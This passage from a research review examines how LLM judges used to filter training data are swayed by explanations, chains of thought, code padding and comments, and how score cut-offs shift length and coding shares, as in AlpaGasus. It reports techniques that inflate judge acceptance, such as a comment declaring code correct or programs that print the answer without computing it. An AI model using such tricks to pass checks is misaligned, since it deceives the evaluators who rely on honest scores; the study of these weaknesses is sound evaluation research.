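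The judges largely followed their prompt, whose criteria included step-by-step reasoning, clarity of explanation and suitability for the pupil's grade, all sensible for a tutor. The ranking also doesn't separate the effect of detail from that of language. The English version came first for 493 of the 628 exercises that GPT-4o-mini solved and the Arabic version for only 38, and Mahran and Simbeck note that Arabic's compact word forms can make a solution seem abrupt next to a longer English one. Every solution was written step by step, so the study doesn't test how the judges would rank one without steps.

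### Adding reasoning to a fixed answer

A cleaner test keeps the answer the same and changes only whether reasoning accompanies it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of 14 judges that can read images. Each judge received an image, a question and a proposed answer, and classified the answer as correct or incorrect. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones. GPT-5.4 mini wrote either a plain justification or a chain of thought to support each answer.

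The judges rejected an average of 42.4% of the wrong answers when they had no explanation, 29.7% when they had a plain justification, and 28.6% when they had a chain of thought. The share of correct answers rejected also fell, from 23.3% without an explanation to 12.6% with a plain justification and 11.7% with a chain of thought. Most of the effect therefore came from having a supporting explanation, and laying it out as a chain of thought added little.

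Cai and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its general willingness to accept. If w is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and r is the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

d′ = z(w) − z(r)

c = ½ [z(w) + z(r)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal distribution. A higher d′ means the judge distinguishes better between correct and wrong answers, and a lower c means it accepts more answers of both kinds. Chains of thought made the judges more lenient, lowering c by an average of 0.45, but the average change in d′ was too small to distinguish from zero.

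On average, an explanation made the judges more lenient only when it supported the particular answer, so extra text alone doesn't account for the effect. Generic explanatory text with nothing specific to the question made the judges slightly stricter, and a chain of thought taken from a different question made all 14 much stricter. Two recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, differed from the average and rejected more of the wrong answers when an explanation was present.

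Many of these questions were hard for the judges, but the effect also appeared on easy ones. In a separate set, the judges could answer 93.2% of the questions themselves. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers to these questions, and 77% when the answers came with a persuasive argument.

The effect carried over to numerical ratings, which are closer to what data filters use. Cai and colleagues tried scales of 0–1, 0–3 and 0–10 and divided each rating by the top of its scale. Explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.08 to 0.15, and by 0.20 to 0.23 when the answer and explanation formed one continuous response, as they usually do in training examples. On a 0–5 scale, 0.20 would be a whole point, enough to move some examples above a cut-off. The questions all depended on images, so the size of the effect may be different for text.

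*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) reports a similar comparison on text alone. Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and 500 GSM8K problems. Ten judges assessed each answer twice, once seeing only the answer and once also seeing the reasoning that led to it. The table shows results for five of the judges, converted from the published percentages into counts, with the answer-only count first.

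| Judge | Factual: wrong answers accepted (of 384) | Factual: correct answers rejected (of 116) | Maths: wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Maths: correct answers rejected (of 470) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 191 → 329 | 18 → 5 | 12 → 26 | 112 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 295 → 354 | 12 → 4 | 25 → 26 | 30 → 1 |
| GPT-4o | 117 → 110 | 13 → 20 | 19 → 20 | 26 → 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 173 → 90 | 10 → 29 | 25 → 28 | 10 → 2 |
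| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 110 → 29 | 11 → 51 | 9 → 11 | 161 → 139 |

On the factual questions, seeing the reasoning made the two small judges more lenient and the three strong ones stricter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught many more wrong answers but also rejected 40 more correct ones. The reasoning is the answering model's private working, full of remarks like "maybe" and "let me make sure", and a strong judge may count these doubts against the answer. A polished solution in a training set would contain fewer of them. When the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers.

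On the maths problems, all ten judges accepted a larger share of the answers when the reasoning was included. Since 94% of the answers were correct, most of the extra acceptances were right. A judge given only a number has to solve the problem itself, while worked steps give it something to check. But Qwen3-8B accepted 12 of the 30 wrong answers when they came without reasoning and 26 when they came with it, so it did little checking. It also rejected 112 correct answers when they came without reasoning, but only one when they came with it. A filter using such a judge would strongly favour worked solutions over bare answers, even if every answer were correct.

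Tu and colleagues also found that inserting true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning made nearly all the judges more likely to reject the answer. The reasoning had to read as a coherent argument to make the judges lenient, so extra length alone doesn't explain their leniency.

### Whether judges check the steps

Favouring worked solutions would be sensible if judges verified each step, because errors would be easier to find. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested whether they do by giving three judges 720 maths solutions, both in their original form and with errors inserted. Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning did not measurably reduce acceptance by any judge. Changing only the final answer reduced acceptance by 75 points for V4-Flash, 64 for Qwen3.6 and 20 for R1-distill.

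In another version, the steps leading to the wrong final answer also contained the wrong value. This version has more errors, so a judge that checked the mathematics should accept it less often. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted it more often than the version with only a wrong final answer (25% against 18% for V4-Flash, 54% against 34% for Qwen3.6). Only R1-distill accepted it less often (62% against 71%). V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 seem to have relied partly on whether the final answer agreed with the steps, and a wrong solution can pass that test if its steps consistently support its answer.

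The wording of a step may also matter. In *C2-Faith* (2026), the faulty steps that o4-mini accepted used procedural words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute" unusually often. The model was better at catching faults in steps with concrete mathematical content such as fractions and roots. This is a correlation, and it may arise because faults in concrete expressions are easier to spot.

Phrases that imitate reflection can also sway a judge, at least in pairwise judgements. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two candidate answers. Judges from the DeepSeek family then favoured the later answer more. Because the phrase wasn't part of either answer, the experiment doesn't show that adding such a phrase to a solution would raise that solution's score.

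### Why log-probability scores favour long steps

As described earlier, a log-probability score s, the average log-probability of a solution's tokens, favours long steps because the first token of a step is hard to predict. Wang, Miao and colleagues call the effect step length confounding. Suppose that the first token of every step has a log-probability of −6 and every other token has −0.4. A step of L tokens then averages

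(−6 − 0.4(L − 1)) / L = −0.4 − 5.6/L

An 8-token step averages −1.10 per token and a 60-token step −0.49, with no change in the quality of the reasoning. The longer step scores higher only because its first token's low score is averaged over more tokens.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole solution. Let Z = n/T be the share of tokens that begin a step, which is 1 divided by the average step length. Let s_first be the average log-probability of those first tokens and s_drop the average of all the others. Then

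s = Z × s_first + (1 − Z) × s_drop

In the simple example, a solution made of 8-token steps scores −1.10 whether it has five steps or fifty. The number of steps and the total length affect the score only through their ratio.

The 800 maths problems in their selection experiment came from the LIMO-v2 dataset. Four source models each wrote five solutions per problem, and each selection method kept five of the 20. The researchers kept sampling until they had enough correct solutions, adding nearly correct ones only for the hardest problems, so differences in correctness can explain little of the selection. The selected solutions had longer steps but were shorter overall, averaging about 9,800 tokens compared with 15,400 for the rest. A developer who checked only total length would have concluded that the filter favoured shorter solutions.

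Total length alone has the opposite effect on the score. Among solutions from the same source model, longer ones had somewhat higher average log-probabilities because later tokens are easier to predict. The bias toward long steps outweighed this effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote longer steps than the other source models and its solutions scored much higher, so the filters selected too many of them.

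*Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (2026) independently found the same pattern. A large Qwen2.5 model scored the first two steps of solutions written by a small one, and longer steps received higher average probabilities on all three maths datasets tested. To correct for this, the paper compares chunks of equal length instead of whole steps. That is practical when a model is choosing how to continue a solution, but harder to apply to a pool of finished solutions.

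### Removing the first-token effect

Wang and colleagues propose two corrections. ASLEC-DROP leaves out the first token of every step and ranks solutions by s_drop:

s_drop = (1/(T − n)) × (sum of log P over all tokens that do not begin a step)

This costs nothing extra to compute, but it discards whatever the first tokens reveal about how well a solution suits the student. ASLEC-CASL keeps them and estimates the effect of their share with a linear regression across all the solutions:

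s = β₁ s_first + β₂ s_drop + γZ + ε

Here ε is the part of the score that the regression doesn't explain. The corrected score is

s_casl = s − γZ

The fitted γ was −0.680 for the whole pool. Because γ is negative, the correction raises the scores of solutions with short steps. For example, Z is 0.10 when steps average 10 tokens and 0.05 when they average 20. The shorter steps lower the uncorrected score by 0.034, equivalent to making every token about 3% less likely. The coefficient was negative for all four source models, from −0.226 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to −1.284 for gpt-oss-120b, so the effect exists within each model's solutions and not only between models.

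Both corrections made the step lengths of selected and unselected solutions much more alike. The researchers then fine-tuned four student models on the selected solutions, using LIMO-v2 and a larger pool of 10,000 problems from AceReason-1.1-SFT. They mainly compared the results with Local LP, an existing method that averages the log-probability within each step and then across steps, using only the question and the few preceding steps as context. On average, ASLEC-DROP beat Local LP by 6.28 percentage points and ASLEC-CASL beat it by 9.08.

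These averages combine ordinary accuracy with the chance of getting at least one of four attempts right, so they don't measure accuracy alone. They also pool datasets with different gains, about 8.5 and 12.1 points on LIMO-v2 but only 4.1 and 6.1 in the published averages for AceReason. The AceReason averages don't match the individual benchmark scores listed beside them, which imply larger gains, so the two headline figures may be too low.

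Part of the improvement comes from avoiding uncorrected scores, which did worse than random selection on two benchmarks. The student Qwen3-4B-Base scored 73.2% on MATH500 after training on LIMO-v2 solutions picked at random, in equal numbers from each source model. It scored 71.6% with solutions selected by Local LP, 59.4% with the plain average log-probability, and 80.0% with ASLEC-CASL. The order was the same on the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students.

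## How judges treat code and terse answers

Judges often reward written explanation, and code and bare answers contain little of it, so a filter might mark both down. When a user asks for a program, judges seem to give extra credit for explanation around the code, and padding the code itself can make them more lenient. When the program is a way of solving a maths problem, there is almost no evidence on whether writing the solution as code lowers its score. Correct answers without any working do score lower with some judges, at least in maths.

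### When the user asks for a program

*Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (Raju, Jain and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to compare answers from different chatbots. On coding prompts, GPT-4o seemed to prefer answers with detailed explanations, even when the other answer had better code. Models with good chat skills but lower scores on programming benchmarks could therefore win more comparisons than models that wrote better programs. To counter this, the researchers told GPT-4o to focus on correctness and not style. They observed the preference while building a benchmark, not in a controlled test that kept the code the same and changed only the explanation.

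*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 judges with developers who chose between two pieces of model-written code. For each pair, a model recorded which answer did better on each of a list of qualities, and a regression estimated how much weight the judges and the developers gave to each quality. In 500 chat conversations about code, the judges gave more weight to explanation than the developers did. The judges tended to prefer longer explanations, while the developers preferred shorter ones, even though the prompt instructed the judges to ignore length.

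The researchers had left out prompts that mainly asked for an explanation, so most of these developers probably just wanted working code. When the task was to complete or edit a file, the judges gave less weight than developers did to whether the code was explicit and clear, so their bias seems to be toward prose about code rather than readable code.

### Changing a program's appearance

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test with 2,000 human-written programs. They used 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. They removed the original comments, then made six changes that don't affect what a program does. Six judge models classified each program as correct or incorrect without running it or seeing a reference solution.

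The table shows the share of Python programs that two of the judges accepted as correct.

| Change to the program | GPT-4o: correct programs | GPT-4o: incorrect programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 64.2% | 19.3% |
| Comment saying "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 82.8% | 34.7% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% | 63.2% | 18.7% |
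| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 87.3% | 44.6% | 73.0% | 31.0% |
| One unused function added | 77.7% | 32.8% | 60.7% | 19.8% |
| Comment implying a beginner wrote it | 79.6% | 29.0% | 53.2% | 13.2% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 48.7% | 14.5% |

A comment declaring the code correct made both judges more lenient, and comments that misdescribe the task made them much stricter. Across all the judges and languages, the misleading comments shifted accuracy by an average of 15.3 percentage points, the beginner comments by 5.6, the renamed variables by 4.3 and the unused function by 3.1. The renamed variables made judges more lenient in 80% of cases, while a single unused function did not consistently make them more lenient or stricter. The shifts hardly differed in size between languages, and larger models were not reliably more robust than smaller ones.

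Adding more unused functions had a clearer effect. Moon and colleagues added eight to Python programs, making them between five and six times as long, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. The share of correct programs that the judge accepted rose from 79.7% to 89.3%, and the share of incorrect ones from 36.5% to 53.4%. On the signal detection measures used earlier for explanations, c fell from about −0.24 to −0.66, while d′ stayed at about 1.2. The padding made the judge more likely to accept any program but hardly changed how well it distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones.

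Longer variable names had a similar effect. When the variables had random one-letter names, the same judge was stricter than it was with the original programs. With random names of two or more letters it was more lenient, and it became more so as the names got longer, although a human reader would probably find 48 random letters harder to follow than the original name.

These results are unusually relevant to data filters because the judges saw one program at a time. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) also has judges score each solution in isolation, partly to limit verbosity bias, but Moon and colleagues' results suggest that isolation is not enough. Asking the judge to write test cases first cut the average shift on incorrect programs from 8.4 to 4.1 points, but lowered overall accuracy on the unchanged programs from 71.6% to 66.8%.

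However, the verdicts were about correctness, while many filters grade quality. A judge that grades quality could reasonably mark down a program with eight functions it never calls.

### Changing the description of the code

A judge's verdict can also change when the code stays the same. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) added short notes about the two candidate answers to the judge's prompt, whether or not the notes were true. The pairs came from *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), and each had one correct and one incorrect answer.

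One note described the first answer as detailed step-by-step reasoning and the second as only the final conclusion. Another described the first as "extended, highly detailed" and the second as concise and to the point. The table shows how often each judge chose the first answer on code-generation tasks.

| Judge | First answer is actually | No note | First labelled step-by-step, second conclusion only | First labelled highly detailed, second concise |
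|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | correct | 61.0% | 73.8% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | incorrect | 55.7% | 68.4% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | correct | 67.5% | 74.4% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | incorrect | 24.6% | 30.2% | 19.8% |
| GPT model | correct | 80.0% | 86.9% | 70.0% |

All three judges chose the first answer more often when the note described it as using step-by-step reasoning. The two Qwen models did so whether that answer was right or wrong, while the researchers tested the GPT model only with the correct answer first. The label "extended, highly detailed" had the opposite effect. The judges therefore seem to have favored reasoning and penalized length, at least when the prompt mentioned them. The wording may explain part of this, because "to-the-point" sounds like praise and "extended" can suggest padding.

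The two Qwen models are small, and their verdicts were not very reliable even without a note. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same verdict twice on only 59% of the code-generation pairs. Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict on only about half of the pairs, and the table leaves out the rest. The GPT model was much more consistent, at 85%, but the notes still affected its verdicts, especially on hard problems. The "highly detailed" label lowered its accuracy from 96.9% to 89.1% on easy pairs and from 60.2% to 45.8% on hard ones.

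A training example could contain this kind of label, for instance if the answer opens by announcing a detailed step-by-step solution. The experiment did not test whether such an opening would have the same effect as a note in the prompt.

### When the program is the reasoning

In a program of thought, code replaces the prose reasoning. The program for the pencil problem contains the same two operations as the numbered solution, but its only explanation of why they are right is the variable names `pencils` and `left`. The answer, 118, appears only when a computer runs the program, so a judge that reads only the text has to work it out.

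A grading rubric can turn these differences into lower marks. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) uses a judge to pick the best of several correct maths solutions based on step-by-step correctness, logical progression, notation and efficiency. The pencil program would probably do well on efficiency, but its marks for logical progression would depend on whether the judge treats a line of code as a step. Rubrics that require clear explanation or every inference, like the one in *LegalOne*, make it even harder for a program to score well.

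Code may also be harder for models to assess. In *Improving LLM Reasoning through Scaling Inference Computation with Collaborative Verification*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models called verifiers to score correct solutions higher than incorrect ones. On programming tasks, verifiers trained on Python code alone did worse and tended to give similar scores to different solutions. The researchers suggest that code is harder for the verifiers to read than ordinary language. They therefore had a model describe each program step by step and gave the verifier both the code and the description.

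This finding shows that the verifiers had trouble telling good code from bad, not that they penalized code. If a filter gives every program a similar score, that score could be high or low. The verifiers also scored solutions by their likelihood and wrote no judgement, so the result may not carry over to an LLM judge.

*Automatic Model Selection with Large Language Models for Reasoning* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a direct comparison. A model solved each GSM8K problem twice, once with a chain of thought and once with a Python program. When the two answers differed, the same model chose between the solutions. The researchers then swapped the order of the options and counted the choices on problems where exactly one solution was right.

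ChatGPT chose the prose solution 89.9% of the time when it came first and 79.7% when it came second. The published accuracies imply that prose was correct in only about half of these cases, so ChatGPT strongly favored it. GPT-4 chose prose 60.3% of the time when it came first and 53.4% when it came second. Prose was correct in about 55% of its cases, so GPT-4 had little or no overall preference, although this estimate rests on only about 75 problems. Codex, a model built for programming, mostly chose whichever solution came first, picking prose 71.9% of the time in first position and 17.3% in second.

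Even ChatGPT's preference may not be about form, because the prompt gave the prose solution's final answer but not the program's output, which the model had to work out itself. One solution in each pair was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how a judge would treat two correct ones. All three models date from 2023 or earlier, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 differed, so current judges may not share ChatGPT's preference.

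No published experiment appears to compare a judge's scores for the same correct solution written as prose and as code. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Liang and colleagues already use a model to translate prose solutions into programs and execute them, and the pairs with matching answers could be used for the test. The AlpaGasus filter removed coding examples at a higher rate than the rest of its pool, but those examples may have been worse or harder to grade. It is plausible that judges penalize code-like reasoning, but there is little direct evidence for it.

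### Correct answers with little or no working

A short answer can omit its working, as in "118.", or show every step in a single line, as in "14 × 12 = 168, and 168 − 50 = 118." The notes in *Bias in the Loop* suggest that a judge may treat the two very differently. The judges favoured an answer labelled concise over one labelled highly detailed, but disfavoured an answer that supposedly gave only its conclusion.

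A further note described the first answer as focused on the final result, with reasoning that might be "brief or noisy", and the second as emphasising steps regardless of the result. On code-generation tasks where the first answer was correct, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose it 61.0% of the time without the note and 49.1% with it. The other two judges chose it about one percentage point more often with the note. Describing an answer as having little reasoning therefore does not always make judges less likely to choose it, although this note also cast some doubt on the other answer. None of these labels changed the answers, so the results show how judges respond to descriptions of terseness rather than to terse answers.

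The better evidence on bare answers comes from the experiment by Tu and colleagues described earlier, which showed judges the same answers with and without reasoning. Some judges, notably Qwen3-8B, rejected far more of the correct maths answers when they came without reasoning. On factual questions, the strong judges did the opposite.

There is therefore more evidence that judges penalise bare maths answers than that they penalise programs, but it covers only verdicts of right or wrong. Any estimate of how many marks out of five a correct "118." would lose is still largely a guess. There is even less evidence about how judges score a compact one-line solution, which a filter might keep while rejecting the bare number.

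### The case for preferring visible working

A judge may be justified in giving a bare answer a low mark. Most filters have no answer key, and a bare number shows no reasoning to check. A correct answer could come from a lucky guess or two mistakes that cancel out, and it would look the same as one reached by sound reasoning. If the judge is uncertain, a lower score is a reasonable way to express that.

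A bare answer may also teach the student model less. "118." omits the multiplication and subtraction, so training on it teaches the student only to produce the result directly. A developer who wants the student to explain its work has another reason to prefer the numbered solution.

These arguments apply less well to programs, which usually include the intermediate steps. Running a program also checks the arithmetic exactly, which reading prose does not. Zhao, Xie and colleagues examined 100 problems that had been solved with either a program or prose, but not both. They found that programs had the advantage in precise calculation and in breaking a problem into parts, while prose had it in understanding the question and reasoning backwards from a known result. A developer might still prefer prose if the student model won't be able to run code in use.

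Some programs do hide their reasoning, however. Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025), in *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, sorted programs that five models wrote for maths problems into six classes. Three of the classes use relevant mathematics, through a library, basic operations or the model's own implementation. The other three are brute-force searches, disorganised programs and programs with "no logic", which return a result without computing it. A "no logic" solution to the pencil problem could look like this:

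```python
boxes = 14
pencils_per_box = 12
handed_out = 50
print(118)
```

The program runs and prints the right number, so it would pass an automatic test of its output. On a set of school-level problems, 16% of the programs written by StarCoder2, an open coding model, had no logic.

A careful judge should mark down programs with no logic, but OpenAI's o3-mini, the judge in this study, identified only 37% of them. Across all the test programs, it chose the right class for 73%, compared with 81% for a simple classifier that used features such as the number of function calls and operations. It tended to treat lines that copy numbers from the question as part of the reasoning, and so classed programs with no logic as basic calculations. The study asked for a class, not a score, but a grader that made the same mistake would give these programs credit for reasoning they don't contain.

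## How a score cut-off changes the mix of training examples

Many of the preferences described so far are modest, but a cut-off can turn them into a clear change in the training set because only the highest-scoring examples pass. The size of the change depends on how closely the score correlates with the preferred feature and on what fraction of the pool the developer keeps.

### From a correlation to a longer training set

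Suppose that scores and answer lengths in a pool have a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ (rho), and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. The developer keeps every example with a score of at least z, which is a share p of the pool. The average score of the kept examples is φ(z)/p, where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off. An example that scores one standard deviation higher is ρ standard deviations longer on average, so

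shift in mean length = ρ × φ(z)/p

Cerón-Rojas and Crossa (2020), in *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response*, apply the same formula to breeders who select plants or animals by an index of measured traits and want to predict how much true genetic merit will improve. In a data filter, the judge's score corresponds to the index, and selecting by that score also changes the length of the examples kept, whether or not the developer wants that.

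| Share kept | Cut-off z | φ(z)/p | Shift if ρ = 0.1 | Shift if ρ = 0.3 | Shift if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | −0.67 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 17.75% | 0.92 | 1.47 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.75 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 1.60 |

If scores have a correlation of 0.3 with answer length, keeping the top-scoring 17.75% of the pool (the share that AlpaGasus kept) makes the average answer 0.44 standard deviations longer, and keeping 1% makes it 0.80 longer. Fein and colleagues found rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.61 for reward models on general prompts, so 0.3 is not unusually high. The shift is proportional to the correlation but grows slowly as the cut-off gets stricter. Going from 17.75% to 1% discards 94% of the remaining examples but less than doubles the shift.

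Many short answers remain after a shift of 0.44. About 32% of the kept answers are shorter than the pool's average, compared with 50% before filtering. The change is proportionally larger among very long answers. The share that are more than two standard deviations longer than the pool's average rises from 2.3% to about 5%.

Most pools have many short answers and a few very long ones, so answer lengths are not normally distributed. The formula usually fits the logarithm of length better. For example, if the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.8, a shift of 0.44 standard deviations makes the typical answer about 42% longer.

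### How much of the shift is bias

Only the part of ρ that remains when quality is held fixed is bias. A simple model makes the distinction precise. Let Q be an answer's quality and L its length, both in standard deviations, and let r be the correlation between them. If the judge's score is

score = aQ + bL + noise

then

ρ = b + a × r

The coefficient b is the length bias, and a × r is the part of the correlation that arises because better answers tend to be longer.

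In a pool where r is 0.4, two judges can both have scores that correlate 0.3 with length, even though one responds mostly to quality (a = 0.6, b = 0.06) and the other mostly to length (a = 0.15, b = 0.24). Keeping the top 17.75% with either judge makes the average answer 0.44 standard deviations longer. Bias accounts for 0.09 of that increase with the first judge and 0.35 with the second. The first judge raises average quality by 0.91 standard deviations, and the second by only 0.36. A developer who compared only average lengths before and after filtering would see no difference between the two judges.

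Longer answers may also be more useful for training. *OpenDataArena* (2025) compared many fine-tuning datasets and found a correlation of 0.81 between a dataset's average response length and the student's performance in maths, and 0.40 across all subjects. The datasets differ in more than length, however. For example, a stronger model may have written the longer answers. Still, the correlation is a reason not to assume that every filter that lengthens the data is faulty.

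### How many examples lie near the cut-off

The effect of a bias also depends on how many scores lie close to the cut-off. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) measured this for three pretraining data filters, which are small classifiers that imitate language models' 0-to-5 ratings of how educational a web page is. They had Qwen2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change the presentation but not the information.

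All three classifiers scored the rewritten pages higher. The average rose from 1.19 to 1.49 for the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a widely used pretraining dataset, and by somewhat more for the other two. With a cut-off of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages passed only after rewriting. These pages could make up a large share of the selected set, because few pages score that high before rewriting.

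The average change in score poorly predicted how many rewritten pages would newly pass a cut-off. FineWeb-Edu's classifier had the smallest average increase, but at a stricter cut-off of 4 it let through the most newly passing pages of the three, about 1%. Some of the increase may reflect real improvement, since a rewrite can remove clutter and make a page easier to learn from. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not train a model on the selected pages.

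Coarse scores cause a further problem for the formula. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* gives an example from breeding. If 10% of the animals have damage and a breeder records only whether each animal is damaged, the other 90% all look the same, so keeping half of the herd improves it as much as keeping the best 5%. An LLM judge that gives most answers the same mark creates the same problem.

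### What AlpaGasus kept

In AlpaGasus (2023), Chen and colleagues filtered the training data of Alpaca, a model that Stanford researchers had made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on 52,002 examples with answers by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They had ChatGPT score each example, then fine-tuned LLaMA with the same settings as Alpaca on the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5.

ChatGPT graded in half points. About 39,000 examples scored at least 4.0, and roughly 30,000 of those, more than half the pool, scored exactly 4.0. Chen and colleagues could therefore keep about 18% of the pool with a cut-off of 4.5, or about 75% with a cut-off of 4.0. To keep an amount in between, they would have needed another way to choose among the tied examples.

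The published explanations suggest that an answer could lose that half point for missing detail, even though the prompt asked only about accuracy. The filter also graded Dolly, a set of 15,000 human-written examples, and 2,996 of them reached 4.5. ChatGPT gave 4.0 to a Dolly answer that defined a bicameral legislature as "A legislative body comprised of two separate chambers." It called the answer accurate, concise and clear, but marked it down because it could have included more information or examples. In the Alpaca data, a list of 17 non-alcoholic drinks got 4.5 even though ChatGPT noticed that it included milkshakes twice.

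Short answers did not always lose marks. ChatGPT gave 5.0 to "George Washington" as the name of the first US president and to "Good luck" as a translation of "Bonne chance". It gave 4.5 to a long explanation of why the sky is blue, though it criticised the length. These are only a few examples, and ChatGPT wrote its explanations after the scores, but they are consistent with it marking answers down for lack of detail when the question leaves room for more.

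When ChatGPT graded for helpfulness instead of accuracy, Chen and colleagues trained on only about 2,000 examples, or 4% of the pool. If the correlation between score and length is 0.3, this stricter selection would raise the shift in mean length from 0.44 to about 0.65 standard deviations. The correlation might also differ, because detail matters more to helpfulness than to accuracy.

### Why fewer coding examples survived

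To find coding examples, Chen and colleagues searched for the names of four programming languages: Java, C++, C# and Python.

| | Before filtering | After filtering | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 52,002 | 9,229 | 17.75% |
| Coding examples | 718 | 85 | 11.84% |
| Coding as a share of the set | 1.38% | 0.92% | |

If coding examples had been kept at the same rate as the other examples, about 127 would have remained. A random draw would rarely differ from that figure by more than 20, so chance does not explain a shortfall of 42. However, the keyword search is crude, since it misses programs in languages not among its keywords and may count a question about pythons or the island of Java as coding.

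A small difference in average score could produce this result. In the normal model, a share of 17.75% corresponds to a cut-off 0.92 standard deviations above the pool's mean, and a share of 11.84% to a cut-off 1.18 standard deviations above the mean. The average score for coding examples would therefore need to be only 0.26 standard deviations lower. Because scores are given in half-points, the difference could be even smaller. If ChatGPT had given 42 of the 718 coding examples (about one in 17) 4.0 instead of 4.5, the filter would have removed as many coding examples as it did.

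The same difference of 0.26 has less effect when the cut-off is loose. A filter that kept 75% of the pool would leave coding with about 88% of its original share of the data, compared with 67% in AlpaGasus. A filter that kept 1% would leave coding with about half of that original share.

The coding answers may have scored lower because they were worse, not because ChatGPT was biased against code. Text-davinci-003 wrote poor code by later standards, and one error can make a whole program useless but leave an essay mostly accurate. Code may also have been harder for ChatGPT to grade, or ChatGPT may have marked programs down for lacking the explanation that judges often reward. Running the programs and comparing the scores of only those that worked would help to separate these possibilities. The published counts can't separate them, so the figure of 0.26 standard deviations is a difference in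 scores, not an estimate of bias.

### Whether the student became worse at coding

Chen and colleagues compared AlpaGasus with the original Alpaca on the WizardLM test set, which has 218 prompts covering 29 skills, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The 7-billion-parameter AlpaGasus matched or beat Alpaca on 22 skills but had no advantage on the other seven, which included code generation. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker coding to the filter, which removed many of the coding examples.

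The evidence that losing coding examples harmed the smaller AlpaGasus model is weak. It was tested on only 18 code-generation prompts, of which it won three, tied five and lost ten. If the two models compared were equally good, a split at least as uneven as ten to three would still occur about 9% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version, trained on the same 9,229 examples, won seven, tied eight and lost three. If losing coding examples had clearly harmed the smaller model, the larger one should have shown some sign of harm too.

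Another weakness is that GPT-4 judged the programs without running them, using a prompt that covered "level of details" as well as accuracy. A filter that favours detailed answers could therefore produce a student whose answers GPT-4 also favours. This concern applies more to AlpaGasus's wins than to its losses on code. However, AlpaGasus kept its overall advantage under a different prompt with an instruction to ignore length. Human raters also preferred the 13-billion-parameter version to Alpaca on 63 of 160 general prompts and preferred Alpaca on 33, with 64 ties.

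Benchmarks with fixed answers can be scored without a judge. HumanEval consists of 164 Python problems with automatic tests, and MMLU asks multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. Chen and colleagues also trained students on a random sample of Alpaca examples, equal in number to those the filter had kept.

| Student size and benchmark | Random 9k | Filtered 9k | Full 52k |
|---|---|---|---|
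| 7B, HumanEval | 11.59 | 12.20 | 11.69 |
| 13B, HumanEval | 15.24 | 15.86 | 15.74 |
| 7B, MMLU | 36.93 | 38.78 | 40.86 |
| 13B, MMLU | 44.98 | 46.12 | 47.89 |

On HumanEval, students trained on the filtered set scored slightly higher than those trained on the full set, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Each difference is smaller than the 0.61 points that one problem is worth, so the results are effectively tied. All the scores are low, which also makes a real loss of ability harder to detect.

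The random selection helps separate the effect of coding's share of the data from the effect of the number of coding examples. Filtering reduced the share by a third and the number from 718 to 85. A random 9,229 examples would contain about 127 coding examples, about 50% more than the filtered set, yet the students trained on them solved about one HumanEval problem fewer than those trained on the filtered set. For these students, neither the number of coding examples nor their share of the data had a visible effect on HumanEval. Better examples could have made up for the smaller number in the filtered set, but the differences in results are too small to confirm this.

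On MMLU, students trained on the filtered data scored lower than those trained on the full data, by 2.08 points for the smaller model and 1.77 for the larger. Students trained on random selections scored even lower. The loss therefore seems to come from training on fewer examples, and choosing them by score recovered part of it.

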